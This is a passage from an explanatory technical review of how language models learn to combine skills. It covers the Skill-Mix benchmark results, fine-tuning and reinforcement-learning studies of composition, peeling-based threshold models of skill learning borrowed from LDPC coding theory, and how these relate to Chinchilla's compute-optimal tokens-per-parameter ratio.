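The result is less surprising given that the scaling law describes loss on new text. If the skills in each new text are chosen at random, nearly all new texts contain combinations missing from the training data, so a low loss on them already means that the model can handle new combinations. The theorem derives what this implies for single skills and groups of skills, but the ability to generalise comes from the scaling law. How a model learns a skill and why the law holds remain open questions.

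The guarantee is also weak at realistic losses. Chinchilla's corrected excess entropy is about 0.16 per token. If the loss on a text's cloze questions is also 0.16, up to 32% of texts are in the error set. For texts that need eight skills, the theorem then guarantees only that 80% of skills have at most 82% of their texts in the error set, which is too loose a bound to show competence. The trend with scale matters more than the absolute numbers.

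The assumption that skills mix randomly is probably the most doubtful. Arora and Goyal defend it by noting that ambiguous pronouns turn up in all kinds of scenes, each of which requires different knowledge. But writers combine some skills far more often than others. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, say that combinations follow a power law, with a few common ones and many rare ones. If so, new texts mostly repeat familiar combinations, and a low loss on them is weaker evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar ones. The theory guarantees competence only on text from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't guarantee that a model can combine two skills that writers rarely use together.

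Arora and Goyal partly allow for this by dividing text into clusters, such as news, science and code, that all draw on the same list of skills. Skills are still mixed at random within each cluster, and the theory can't predict how fast the loss falls in each one.

### Skill-Mix

In October 2023, a group that included both theorists published *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), a direct test of whether models can combine skills. The test uses 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the inference "if P then Q; P; hence Q"). All have an entry or listing in Wikipedia, so they should appear in every model's training data. The test also uses 100 topics that are fairly rare in text, such as gardening. For each task, a program picks k skills and one topic at random, and the model has to write a sensible text about the topic that shows all the skills in at most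 k − 1 sentences. The instructions define each skill and give an example, and the model may revise its first answer.

One task asked for a text about duelling with a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote as a boastful duellist. The duellist claims that victory is "as certain as an object's fall to the ground", claims to be nimble like most renowned duellists, and says that only uneven ground could cause a loss. GPT-4 used one sentence too many and corrected this when asked to check. When the researchers tried four-skill tasks themselves, they needed more than seven minutes per task on average.

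A text can earn k + 3 points, one for each of the k skills and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and respecting the length limit. Each model wrote three texts for each of 100 combinations of skills (30 for Falcon, a large model). GPT-4 graded every text three times, and the majority decided each point. The table gives the percentage of combinations for which at least one of the three texts earned full marks. The strict version leaves out the 17 most common skills and gives no point for a skill that the text names.

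| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22 | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, strict version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |

The scores depend heavily on the grader. When the largest LLaMA-2 model graded the answers, the smallest LLaMA-2 model got full marks on 53% of the two-skill tasks, instead of 5%. Using human graders would not easily fix this, because in a small trial with five language researchers, their scores differed more from one another than their average differed from GPT-4's scores.

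The results loosely fit the theory, since larger models within a family tended to combine skills better. They don't test the rate of improvement, because Yu and colleagues did not measure performance on single skills, where the predicted doubling starts. The tasks also require a model to write, while the theory covers answering questions about a given text.

Yu and colleagues also used the scores to argue that GPT-4 is more than a stochastic parrot, by which they mean that it correctly combines skills and topics that never occur together in its training data. They could not inspect that data, so they took frequencies from RedPajama, a public collection of text. After removing the common skills, they put the average frequency of a skill at no more than 0.0144, that of a topic at no more than 0.0022, and the number of sentences at no more than 50 billion. If skills occur independently of each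 other, the share of five-skill tasks with a match in the collection is at most

0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 5 × 10^10 ≈ 0.07.

GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of such tasks, so at least two-fifths of its successes would be new combinations. For six skills, the limit is 0.1% and GPT-4 scored 8%, so nearly all of its successes would be new.

The case for five skills is fragile. The team checked independence only for pairs of skills, and GPT-4 may have trained on much more text than RedPajama contains. For a training set of 2 trillion tokens, some of the same researchers later estimated 11%, which leaves almost no margin. The case for six skills has enough margin that it would still hold after a correction of that size.

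### Teaching models to combine skills

Skill-Mix left open whether small models lack the capacity to combine skills or just the practice. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) gave two small models practice. They had GPT-4 write texts that each used one, two or three skills, kept the 13,957 that got full marks, and used them to fine-tune the models (train the finished models further). The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. Skills from other categories, such as logic and common sense, appeared only on their own. The table gives the percentage of tasks that got full marks when the models were tested on these other skills and new topics.

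| Model | Fine-tuned on texts with | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | no fine-tuning | 46 | 28 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| | 1 skill | 87 | 43 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| | 1 to 3 skills | 96 | 78 | 37 | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | no fine-tuning | 85 | 48 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| | 1 skill | 97 | 64 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| | 1 to 3 skills | 97 | 86 | 49 | 26 | 13 |

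Training on single skills nearly doubled LLaMA's score on them but barely changed its score on tasks that required three. Training on combinations raised the three-skill score from 4% to 37%, even though the models had never seen these particular skills combined. The models also improved on tasks with four and five skills, although no training text contained that many. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general "meta-skill" of combining. When they replaced GPT-4 as grader with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which had not written the training texts, the results followed a similar pattern, and most scores were higher. They could not afford to repeat the training with different random starting points.

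These gains are larger than Arora and Goyal's theory predicts, since in that theory a model can't combine more skills than its training texts do. But the theory fits another finding, that models learn more from texts that combine more skills. Training on 8,000 texts, some of them with three skills, raised LLaMA's score for combining four skills to 11%, while training on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills left it at 1%.

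Wei, Du and colleagues found a similar effect in training models to follow users' instructions. Adding 500 examples that combined two skills to 4,000 that each used one raised a model's score on the test WildBench from −22.75 to 23.91. They also compared combining skills at random with choosing combinations from a map of which skills occur together in real instructions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that could already follow instructions scored 34.2 before this training, 30.8 after training on random combinations, and 36.3 after training on chosen ones. They suspect that random mixing produces incoherent instructions, which is another sign that skills in real text don't mix at random.

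In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) combined skills that a model had learned separately. They trained a set of new vocabulary items for each of two Skill-Mix skills, modus ponens and the statistical syllogism, and left the 3-billion-parameter model itself unchanged. Each training text combined one of these two skills with up to two other skills, but no text combined both. When the instructions included both sets of items, the model could usually show both skills in one text. In a separate experiment with operations on digits, they varied how many operations the training examples combined. One new operation worked in unfamiliar pairs 36% of the time after training on that operation alone, and 85% of the time after training on groups of up to three.

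### Combinations under reinforcement learning

Since 2025, much of this research has used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Researchers now mostly test mathematics and programming skills instead of literary ones, using tasks where a program can check the answer.

Here too, practice on separate skills often fails to carry over to problems that combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time. The models often solved more than 69% of the problems that needed only one of the skills, but almost always failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared practice on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, with practice on sequences of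 them. Practice on single operations helped little with sequences of insertions, and hardly at all when insertions and deletions alternated. Practice on sequences improved performance on sequences and, in most cases, on single operations too.

One of their explanations is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes twenty steps without an error only 36% of the time. Learning single operations also doesn't prepare a model for the situations that earlier steps create.

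Starting with a few combined examples can make reinforcement learning much more effective. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the task was to solve chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended this ability to chains of three to five problems in models that had first learned from two-part examples, but it brought no improvement in models that had seen only separate problems, even though they could solve the individual parts. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of four operations on strings of letters. Models that first practised on worked combinations reached about 40% accuracy, which reinforcement learning raised to about 50%. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3%, even with twice as much training, probably because they almost never produced a correct answer that training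 could strengthen.

Other results are more favourable to separate practice. *Select and Improve* acknowledges a conflict with 2025 work by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models that had mastered the separate skills needed less than 10% of the combined examples to adapt to the full task. These findings are compatible if separate practice provides the parts and a small amount of combined practice teaches a model to connect them. The amount needed seems to depend on the task and on what the model already knows.

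Once a model can combine a few skills, it can often combine more, as Zhao and colleagues found with fine-tuning. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems built from two linked parts raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. The structure of a combination matters as well as its size. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models learned calculations that split into two equal halves earlier than they learned long chains of the same kinds of steps. In Arora and Goyal's 2023 theory, by contrast, a combination is a set of skills with no order or structure.

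As a test of leading models, Skill-Mix now belongs to history. The official code of *Skill-Mix* offers only models from 2023 as built-in options, and Berthon and colleagues used the test to study a small model, with the much newer GPT-5 as grader. One of its successors, Skill²-Bench, measures how reliably models switch between skills within a long task. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026), which introduced it, defines the difficulty of switching from skill a to skill b as

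average accuracy on a and b separately / accuracy on tasks that need a and then b,

with a small constant added above and below the line. Values above 1 are supposed to indicate a hard switch. But if a model gets each part right 90% of the time and a task requires both, it would succeed on 81% of tasks even if switching caused no trouble at all, and the ratio would already be 1.11.

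## April 2024: learning one new skill per text, and the threshold this creates

Arora and Goyal's theory does not explain how a model learns skills from reading texts. In April 2024, Liao and colleagues kept the graph of texts and skills and added a simple rule for learning. When each text involves several skills, a learner that follows this rule knows little until the number of texts per skill reaches a threshold. A small amount of extra text then lets it learn most of the remaining skills.

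### One new skill at a time

The paper's simplest learner, the 1-skill learner, can learn from a text only if it already knows all but one of the skills in it. Once it has learned that skill, it recognises it in every other text. It goes through the training texts repeatedly until it can learn nothing new from them. Mathematicians call this procedure peeling.

Suppose there are five skills, a to e, and five texts that involve the skills {a}, {a, b}, {b, c, d}, {d, e} and {c, d, e}. The learner acquires a from the first text and then b from the second, where b is the only unknown skill left. The third text contains two unknown skills, c and d, the fourth contains d and e, and the fifth contains c, d and e. The learner therefore can't acquire any more skills, even by rereading the texts. The skills c, d and e form a stopping set, which is a group of unlearned skills such that every text involving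 any of them involves at least two.

One more text that involves only e lets the learner acquire c, d and e. Once it knows e, it can learn d from {d, e} and then c from {c, d, e}. This takes one pass if the learner reads the new text first, but if it reads that text last, it needs a second pass to learn d and c. The order never affects which skills the learner ends up with, because learning a skill can only reduce the number of unknowns in other texts. Darling and Norris (2005) proved that order doesn't matter for peeling in general in *Structure of large random hypergraphs*.

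### The same procedure repairs damaged messages

Liao and colleagues took their rule from communications engineering. Suppose a sender transmits a string of bits, some get lost on the way, and the receiver can see which positions are empty. To let the receiver recover lost bits, the sender adds extra ones, chosen so that certain groups of bits, called checks, always contain an even number of 1s. If a check covers four bits and the receiver has 1, 0 and 0, the missing bit must be 1. If two of the four are missing, the check alone can't determine either.

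The receiver therefore looks for a check with exactly one missing bit and fills it in. This may leave another check with only one missing bit, so the receiver repeats the search until no such check remains. *LDPC Codes* (Siegel, 2007) gives an example with seven bits in overlapping circles, where each circle is a check. If one or two bits are missing, some circle contains exactly one of them. The receiver uses that circle to recover the bit, then recovers the other missing bit, if there is one, from any circle that contains it.

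In low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which Robert Gallager invented in 1960, each check covers only a few of the bits, which makes repair fast even for long messages. Wi-Fi and digital television use these codes. A missing bit corresponds to an unknown skill and a check corresponds to a text, so filling in the only missing bit in a check is the same step as learning the only new skill in a text.

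The term "stopping set" also comes from coding theory. Schwartz and Vardy, in *On the Stopping Distance and the Stopping Redundancy of Codes*, credit Di and four colleagues with showing that stopping sets completely determine when this method of repair fails. They also show that extra checks, made by combining existing ones, can break up small stopping sets even though the extra checks add no information. The five texts above allow something similar. The texts {d, e} and {c, d, e} differ only in c, so a learner that could compare texts might isolate c, then learn d from {b, c, d}, and finally e, without a sixth text. The five texts therefore contain enough information, and the 1-skill learner gets stuck because of its rule. A language model adjusts to many texts at once, so it may not have the same limitation.

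A teacher could also free a stuck learner by supplying a few skills directly. In the example, e alone is enough. But Jiang, Upadhyaya and colleagues proved in *Stopping Set Elimination for LDPC Codes* that finding the smallest sufficient set of missing bits is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

The comparison with codes has limits. Engineers design a code's checks so that repair will succeed, whereas nobody designs the graph of texts and skills. Most bits also usually arrive intact, but the learner starts with every skill unknown, so it can only begin with texts that involve a single skill.

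### How much stays unlearned

Let c be the average number of skills per text and r the ratio of texts to skills (the earlier T/R, with skills in place of concepts). Liao and colleagues assume that the number of skills in a text follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent random events. With c = 3, for example, 5% of texts involve no skill, 15% involve one and 22% involve three. Each text's skills are picked at random, with every skill equally likely, so each skill appears in c × r texts on average.

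Let q be the share of skills that the learner has not learned. To find an equation for q, take any one skill and a text that involves it. The text can teach this skill only if the learner already knows all the others in it. For a Poisson distribution, the number of other skills in such a text also averages c, so the number of unknown ones among them averages cq. The probability that there are none is e^(−cq). Of the c × r texts that involve the skill, an average of c × r × e^(−cq) can therefore teach it. The skill stays unlearned if there is no such text at all, and the probability of that is

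q = exp(−c r exp(−cq)).

This argument treats the texts around a skill as independent of each other, which is accurate for very large random graphs.

Starting with q = 1 on the right-hand side and repeatedly substituting the result gives the share of skills still unlearned after each round. With five skills per text and three texts per skill, the shares are 90%, 85%, 81%, 77%, 72%, 67%, 59%, 45%, 21% and 0.5%. Learning starts slowly because only 3.4% of the texts involve a single skill. As the learner acquires more skills, more texts have just one unknown skill left, and the last three rounds account for more than half of the learning.

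Liao and colleagues measure the result by the test error, which is the probability that a new text contains at least one skill the learner doesn't know. This probability is 1 − e^(−cq).

### Where the jump comes from

Solving the equation for r gives the amount of text at which a given share q stays unlearned:

r = −ln(q) e^(cq) / c.

When each text contains one skill on average, the share of skills left unlearned falls as texts are added, from 57% with one text per skill to 19% with two and 6% with three.

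With five skills per text, the formula gives 1.90 texts per skill for q = 90% and 2.46 for q = 77%, but only 1.69 for q = 50%. The learner starts with every skill unknown, so it has to get past 77% to reach 50%, which takes 2.46 texts per skill. With that much text, it keeps learning until the formula gives 2.46 again, when only about five skills in a million are still unknown.

The jump therefore lies at a local maximum of the formula. Setting its slope to zero gives

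−q ln(q) = 1/c.

The left-hand side has a maximum of 1/e, at q = 1/e, or about 37%. For c below e (2.718), the equation has no solution, so the unlearned share falls smoothly as the amount of text grows. For c above e, it has two solutions, and the larger one gives the share at which the jump begins. The table compares thresholds calculated from these formulas with the approximate values that Liao and colleagues give for their plots of the test error.

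| Skills per text (c) | Threshold in texts per skill, calculated | Threshold in the 2024 plots | Unlearned just below | Unlearned just above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.04 | about 1 | 54% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.47 | about 1.5 | 70% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 2.46 | about 2.5 | 77% | 0.0005% |
| 6 | 4.53 | – | 82% | almost none |

The calculated and plotted values agree. With five skills per text, going from 2.4 to 2.5 texts per skill, or 4% more text, reduces the share of skills left unlearned from 82% to about four in a million. Nearly all the skills still unlearned at 2.5 texts per skill appear in no training text.

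Darling, Levin and Norris, in *Continuous and discontinuous phase transitions in hypergraph processes*, had already solved a more general version of this problem, which allows any mixture of text sizes. The shape of their formula, which is like the one for r above, determines whether growth is smooth or sudden. They also proved that large random graphs behave this way. If the amount of text is exactly at the threshold, the jump happens with probability one half.

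### Simple texts start the process

More skills per text raise the threshold, because fewer texts start out with a single unknown skill. With six skills per text, a learner just below the threshold has learned 18% of the skills, even though each skill appears in about 27 texts. In Arora and Goyal's result, by contrast, texts that need more skills give a better guarantee, but they compare texts at the same loss, while Liao and colleagues compare them at the same number of texts per skill. The two results are compatible if texts with many skills teach a lot to a learner past the early stage of learning.

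The threshold depends much more on the simplest texts than on the average one. In an example by Darling and Norris, translated here into texts and skills, each text has seven places, and each place holds a skill with a probability of 90%, for an average of 6.3 skills per text. With 1,185 texts per skill, peeling reaches only about 2% of the skills, but with 1,200 it reaches nearly all of them. If the number of skills per text followed a Poisson distribution with the same average, the threshold would be only 5.5 texts per skill. The difference arises because 1.2% of the Poisson texts involve exactly one skill, compared with about six in a million of the texts in the first example.

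Nobody knows how the number of skills varies from one real text to another, so the thresholds in the table are a poor guide to real text. But the calculation suggests that a few simple texts could be very useful. When texts involve six skills on average, replacing one in twenty with a single-skill text lowers the threshold from 4.53 to 2.64.

Mixing texts that involve different numbers of skills can also produce more than one jump. Darling and colleagues give a case in which, out of every 1,000 texts, one involves a single skill, five involve three skills and 994 involve 200. By their formula, the share of skills learned jumps from 32% to 80% at about 152 texts per skill, and from 93% to nearly 100% at about 190. The texts with one or three skills cause the first jump. The 200-skill texts cause the second, because they become useful only when the learner knows almost all the skills in them.

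### Learners that can handle two new skills

The rule that a text can teach only one new skill is strict, so Liao and colleagues also study more capable learners. They again borrow from engineering, this time using slotted ALOHA, a scheme for sharing one radio channel among many devices. Each device sends its packet of data in a randomly chosen time slot, and packets in the same slot interfere. If the devices send copies in several slots, the receiver can decode a packet that arrived alone, subtract its copies from the other slots, and so uncover more packets. Here a slot corresponds to a text and a packet to a skill.

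Some receivers can separate two or more overlapping packets. *Poisson Receivers* (2020), which Chang co-wrote, describes all such receivers by a single function, the probability of decoding a given packet when the number of packets in its slot is Poisson with a given average. A "Poisson learner" has the same kind of function for skills. The 2-skill learner, for example, learns from a text with at most two unknown skills. A given unknown skill is then within reach if the text contains no other unknown skill or only one other, so the equation becomes

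q = exp(−c r (1 + cq) exp(−cq)).

Liao and colleagues put the 2-skill learner's threshold at about 0.5 texts per skill for c = 4 and about 0.6 for c = 5, far below the 1-skill learner's 1.5 and 2.5. In the small example, the 2-skill learner would have learned skills c and d together from the text {b, c, d} and would not have got stuck.

Solving the equation gives a slightly lower threshold for c = 5, about 0.53. For c = 4, the unlearned share falls continuously, though its drop from 60% to 30% between 0.41 and 0.45 texts per skill looks like a jump on a plot. For this learner, a true jump requires more than about 4.2 skills per text. A more capable learner therefore needs less text and learns less abruptly, unless the texts also become more complex.

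Another variant has two classes of skills, such as mathematics and physics. The learner can learn from a text that contains at most one unknown skill of each class. Liao and colleagues calculated the learner's progress for texts with an average of three skills of one class and seven of the other. Both classes had the same threshold, because progress in one class leaves fewer unknown skills in the texts that teach the other. If language models learn in a similar way, abilities in different subjects could appear at the same time even if nobody added text specifically about each of them.

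### Links between learned skills

Knowing skills separately may not be enough to use them together. Liao and colleagues therefore draw a second graph, which links two learned skills if they appear in the same training text. They compare using this graph to giving a model a prompt that involves some skills and having it predict the next skill. For this to work widely, most of the learned skills should belong to a single large connected group, called a giant component.

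The condition for a giant component follows from counting neighbours, as in the simplest random graph. Starting from a learned skill, one can follow links to c × r further texts on average. Each leads to c further skills on average, and the learner knows a share 1 − q of them. A giant component appears if this gives more than one new learned skill per step:

c² r (1 − q) > 1.

With one skill per text, the learner steadily learns separate skills, but the texts rarely connect them. At 1.5 texts per skill, it has learned 65% of the skills and the graph still consists of small fragments. The giant component appears just above that point. With five skills per text, the condition for a giant component is already met at about one text per skill, but the component can't be larger than the set of learned skills, which is then very small. At the learning threshold of about 2.5 texts per skill, the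 component suddenly grows to include nearly all skills, so the learner acquires the skills and their connections together.

Liao and colleagues state that a giant component needs at least 1.1 texts per skill, at c = 1.29. But their own condition allows fewer, since at c = 3 it holds from about 0.71 texts per skill. They also compared the predicted sizes with simulations, averaged over 100 random graphs with 20,000 nodes each. The match was less close for one and two skills per text. The derivation assumes the learner acquired each skill independently, which fails when texts involve few skills.

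### Specialist skills that need basic ones

Developers often fine-tune a general model on specialist text. To represent this, Liao and colleagues add a layer of specialist skills, each of which requires some number of basic skills. They call a specialist skill "learnable" if the learner already knows all its prerequisites. (Nayak and Varshney later use the word to mean that a model of a given size has room for a concept.) A specialist text is useful only if every specialist skill in it is learnable.

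In the paper's example, on average, a basic text involves three basic skills, a specialist text involves three specialist skills, and a specialist skill has three basic skills as prerequisites. Just below the threshold for basic skills, the learner has not learned 54% of them, so it knows all the prerequisites of only 20% of specialist skills, and 9% of specialist texts are useful. Just above the threshold, it knows all the prerequisites of 74% of specialist skills, and 46% of specialist texts are useful. With 1.5 basic texts per basic skill, these figures are 96% and 89%.

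The model therefore has two thresholds, and Liao and colleagues place both at about one text per skill. If there is too little basic text, adding specialist text hardly helps, because most of it involves skills whose prerequisites the learner lacks. Once the basics are in place, the learner still needs enough specialist text to start a second round of peeling. This would explain why the same specialist training can work well on one language model and fail on another. The explanation assumes that a specialist text is worthless if the learner lacks a prerequisite for even one of its skills, which seems too strict for real reading.

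### How much depends on the assumptions

The least realistic assumption is probably that all skills are equally frequent. It makes the test error fall much too fast above the threshold. With three skills per text, the error is 0.8% at two texts per skill and 0.04% at three, so 50% more text removes about 95% of the errors. In the Chinchilla formula, ten times as much text only halves the part of the loss that comes from limited data. In the 2023 quantization model, the error declines slowly because skill frequencies follow a power law.

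Unequal frequencies also make jumps less likely. Repeating the derivation with unequal frequencies shows that they can only raise the minimum number of skills per text for a jump above 2.718. With exponentially distributed frequencies, for example, the minimum is 3.4, and the jump in the first row of the table disappears. The version with several classes of skills and texts can represent unequal frequencies, but the paper's main thresholds don't include them.

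Repeated passes through the texts also matter, but peeling usually needs only a few. *Parallel Peeling Algorithms* (2013) proves this for the simpler case where every skill appears in the same number of texts. If there is enough text for peeling to succeed, the number of rounds grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of texts, so a thousand times more text hardly changes it. Peeling takes much longer close to the threshold, and Liao and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds of the calculation for their plots.

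But a learner that reads each text only once, as Nayak and Varshney assume, can't go back to texts that were too difficult the first time. It learns a new skill from the next text with probability cq e^(−cq). With five skills per text, it learns 10% of the skills after 2.5 texts per skill, 50% after 6.6 and 90% after 7.9. Learning still speeds up sharply, but there is no jump, and the learner needs about three times as much text as one that can reread.

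Liao and colleagues question their model's all-or-nothing learning and suggest a version in which a learner can partly know a skill. They also point out that the model treats each text as an unordered set of skills, though the order of ideas in a real text can matter, and that nobody knows how gradient descent turns a sequence of tokens into a skill.

The equation doesn't include model size, so even the smallest language model would acquire every skill given enough text. However, many of the sudden improvements that Wei and colleagues collected in 2022 appeared in large models but not small ones. Liao and colleagues suggest that the number of parameters may limit how many skills a network can store, but their model doesn't include such a limit, which Nayak and Varshney later added.

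The paper contains no experiment on a language model. Its simulations use random graphs that satisfy the theory's assumptions, so they test the mathematics but not whether models learn this way. Liao and colleagues think the theory would be hard to test on natural language because nobody can list the skills in a text. They propose building an artificial language with a few known skills, such as a simple programming language, and training small transformers on it.

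## October 2024: a layer of concepts, and which of them a model can learn

In October 2024, Nayak and Varshney extended Liao and colleagues' theory by limiting how much a model of a given size can learn. They kept the peeling rule but put a layer of concepts between the texts and the skills, and set the number of concepts a model can hold in proportion to its size. Their result for how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and text agrees with the Chinchilla rule. The journal version of their paper appeared in 2025.

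### Unlearnable, learnable and learned

In the new graph, texts link only to concepts, and skills form further layers above the concepts. Nayak and Varshney compare this separation to established models of human cognition.

A model with room for R concepts has N = ςR parameters, where ς (a form of sigma) is the number of parameters per concept. A training set of T text pieces has D = τT tokens, where τ is the number of tokens per text.

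A figure in the 2025 paper by Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, which extends the theory, sorts concepts into three groups:

| State of the concept | Reason | Effect of more parameters | Effect of more text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable | the model has no room for it | can make it learnable | none |
| Learnable but not learned | there is room, but peeling got stuck | none, or harmful | can make it learned |
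| Learned | some text contained it as the only unknown | can be harmful | none |

A small example illustrates the harmful effects in the third column. Suppose five texts involve the concepts {a, f}, {a, b}, {b, c, d}, {d, e} and {c, d, e}, and a model has room for every concept except f. The graph then contains no link to f, so the first text counts as {a}. The five texts now match those in the earlier peeling example, so the model learns a and b but not c, d or e. With more text, it could learn those three as well, but it could not learn f from any amount of text.

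A larger model that also has room for f learns nothing from the original five texts, because each text contains at least two concepts it hasn't learned. The smaller model learned two concepts from the same texts. The larger model needs extra text, such as one about f alone, before its extra room is useful.

Nayak and Varshney use a random graph in which the average number of concepts per text is the same value, c, for every model size. Having room for more concepts still makes learning harder, because the same number of links is spread over more concepts, so each concept appears in fewer texts.

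The theory predicts how many concepts a model can learn but not which ones. It treats all concepts as equally common, so the choice makes no difference to the result. In the quantization model, by contrast, language models learn the most frequently used quanta first. Nayak and Varshney acknowledge that their concepts have no order except the one in which peeling happens to reach them. Their theory therefore can't predict whether a model with a billion parameters will know a particular fact.

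### Dividing a fixed budget

Substituting N = ςR and D = τT into the training cost C = 6ND gives

R × T = C / (6ςτ).

A fixed budget therefore fixes the product of concepts and texts. Doubling the room for concepts halves the number of texts and cuts the texts per concept to a quarter. Nayak and Varshney look for the split at which the model learns the most concepts. If q is the share of learnable concepts left unlearned, which depends on the number of texts per concept, the quantity to maximise is

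number learned = R × (1 − q).

For their plot of the best splits, they chose 200,000 parameters per concept, 800,000 tokens per text and six concepts per text. At these values, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, has room for 350,000 concepts and trains on 1.75 million texts. That is five texts per concept, just above the peeling threshold of 4.53 for texts with six concepts.

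The table compares models trained with the same budget of 5.76 × 10^23 operations, from large models trained on little text to small models trained on a lot. The number of concepts learned comes from the threshold equation of April 2024. For comparison, the last column gives the excess entropy from Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit to the Chinchilla data.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters (billions) | Learnable concepts | Learned concepts | Excess entropy, from the corrected fit |
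|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 139 | 693,000 | 14,000 | 0.162 |
| 10 | 98 | 490,000 | 24,000 | 0.158 |
| 16 | 77 | 387,000 | 41,000 | 0.157 |
| 18 | 73 | 365,000 | 60,000 | 0.157 |
| 18.2 | 73 | 363,000 | 363,000 | 0.157 |
| 20 | 69 | 346,000 | 346,000 | 0.157 |
| 40 | 49 | 245,000 | 245,000 | 0.159 |
| 80 | 35 | 173,000 | 173,000 | 0.163 |

The smallest model, in the bottom row, has more text than it needs and learns everything it has room for. Larger models learn more, up to about 73 billion parameters. Beyond that size, there is too little text per concept for peeling to start, and the number of concepts learned drops sharply. Hoffmann and colleagues had also plotted loss against model size at fixed compute, and found the lowest loss at an intermediate size.

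### What the finite-size formula adds

The threshold equation holds for infinitely large graphs, in which the jump is perfectly sharp. In a finite graph, peeling sometimes succeeds by chance slightly below the threshold and sometimes fails by chance slightly above it. Nayak and Varshney adapted a formula that coding theorists use for this effect in damaged messages.

They treat the R learnable concepts as the lost bits of a message and add R dummy concepts that are known from the start, so exactly half of the enlarged message is missing. (The proportion of dummies doesn't affect which real concepts peeling reaches, and they chose one half for convenience.) Let ε* be the largest share of missing bits that peeling could repair in a very long message with the same pattern of links. Then

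q ≈ 2ν* × Q(√(2R) × (ε* − 1/2) / α),

where Q(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is more than z standard deviations above its mean. The numbers ν* and α depend on how the links are distributed. If ε* is well above one half, Q is close to zero and the model learns nearly everything. If ε* is well below one half, Q is close to 1 and peeling gets stuck.

The factor √(2R) makes the transition narrower as models grow. For texts with six concepts, α is about 0.59 near the threshold. In a model with room for 350,000 concepts, one standard deviation is only 0.03 texts per concept, or about 0.13 tokens per parameter. The sharp drop in the table becomes a very steep slope, and the best ratio moves slightly to the safe side of it, from 18.1 to about 18.5 tokens per parameter. For a model a hundred times smaller, the slope is ten times wider and the best ratio is about 21.

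### Where the 20 tokens per parameter come from

From N = ςR and D = τT it follows that

tokens per parameter = (τ/ς) × (T/R).

With the published constants, τ/ς is 800,000/200,000, or 4, so the best ratio is about 4 times the threshold of 4.53, or 18 tokens per parameter. This is close to the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues found, but the match with Chinchilla is not evidence for the theory, because Nayak and Varshney set τ, ς and the number of concepts per text by hand. The threshold comes from their choice of six concepts per text. With five, the same calculation gives 10 tokens per parameter, and with seven it gives 36.

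The constants are hard to interpret. A text of 800,000 tokens has roughly 600,000 English words, as many as several novels, and the model is assumed to find six concepts in it. In 2025, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues used 2,500 parameters per concept and 10,000 tokens per text, which is closer to a long article. Both values are 80 times smaller than before, so their quotient is still 4 and the best ratio of tokens to parameters doesn't change. Chinchilla, however, would now have room for 28 million concepts instead of 350,000, and data on the best ratio can't show which number is closer to the truth.

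The formula for training compute, 6ND, also conflicts with the learning rule, because it counts the compute for processing each token once, while peeling relies on rereading. If a model could read each text only once, the best ratio with the same constants would be about 59 tokens per parameter.

### The missing cliff

The theory also predicts the shape of the curve around the best split, and this prediction doesn't depend on matching the number 20. At 16 tokens per parameter, there are four texts per concept, and the threshold equation predicts that the model learns only 11% of the learnable concepts. A model would reach this ratio if it grew from 70 to 87.5 billion parameters while the text stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens. It would then have room for 437,500 concepts but learn only 47,000 of them, compared with 350,000 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

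Measured losses show nothing like this. In the last column of the table, the excess entropy at 10 tokens per parameter is less than 1% higher than at 20. A smooth formula could in principle hide a cliff, but then it should predict individual training runs badly near the cliff. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, provide a good check. They fitted several formulas to the losses of hundreds of models, including a public collection of 404 runs called Farseer. Their own formula,

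L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k,

is the Chinchilla formula with one extra exponent, k. They fitted it to the cheaper Farseer runs and predicted the 112 most expensive ones, with ratios from 1.8 to 158 tokens per parameter. The average error was 0.60%. For runs with 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, the range where the cliff should be, it was 0.88%. A smooth curve could hardly do so well if models on one side of 18 tokens per parameter lacked most of what models on the other side had learned.

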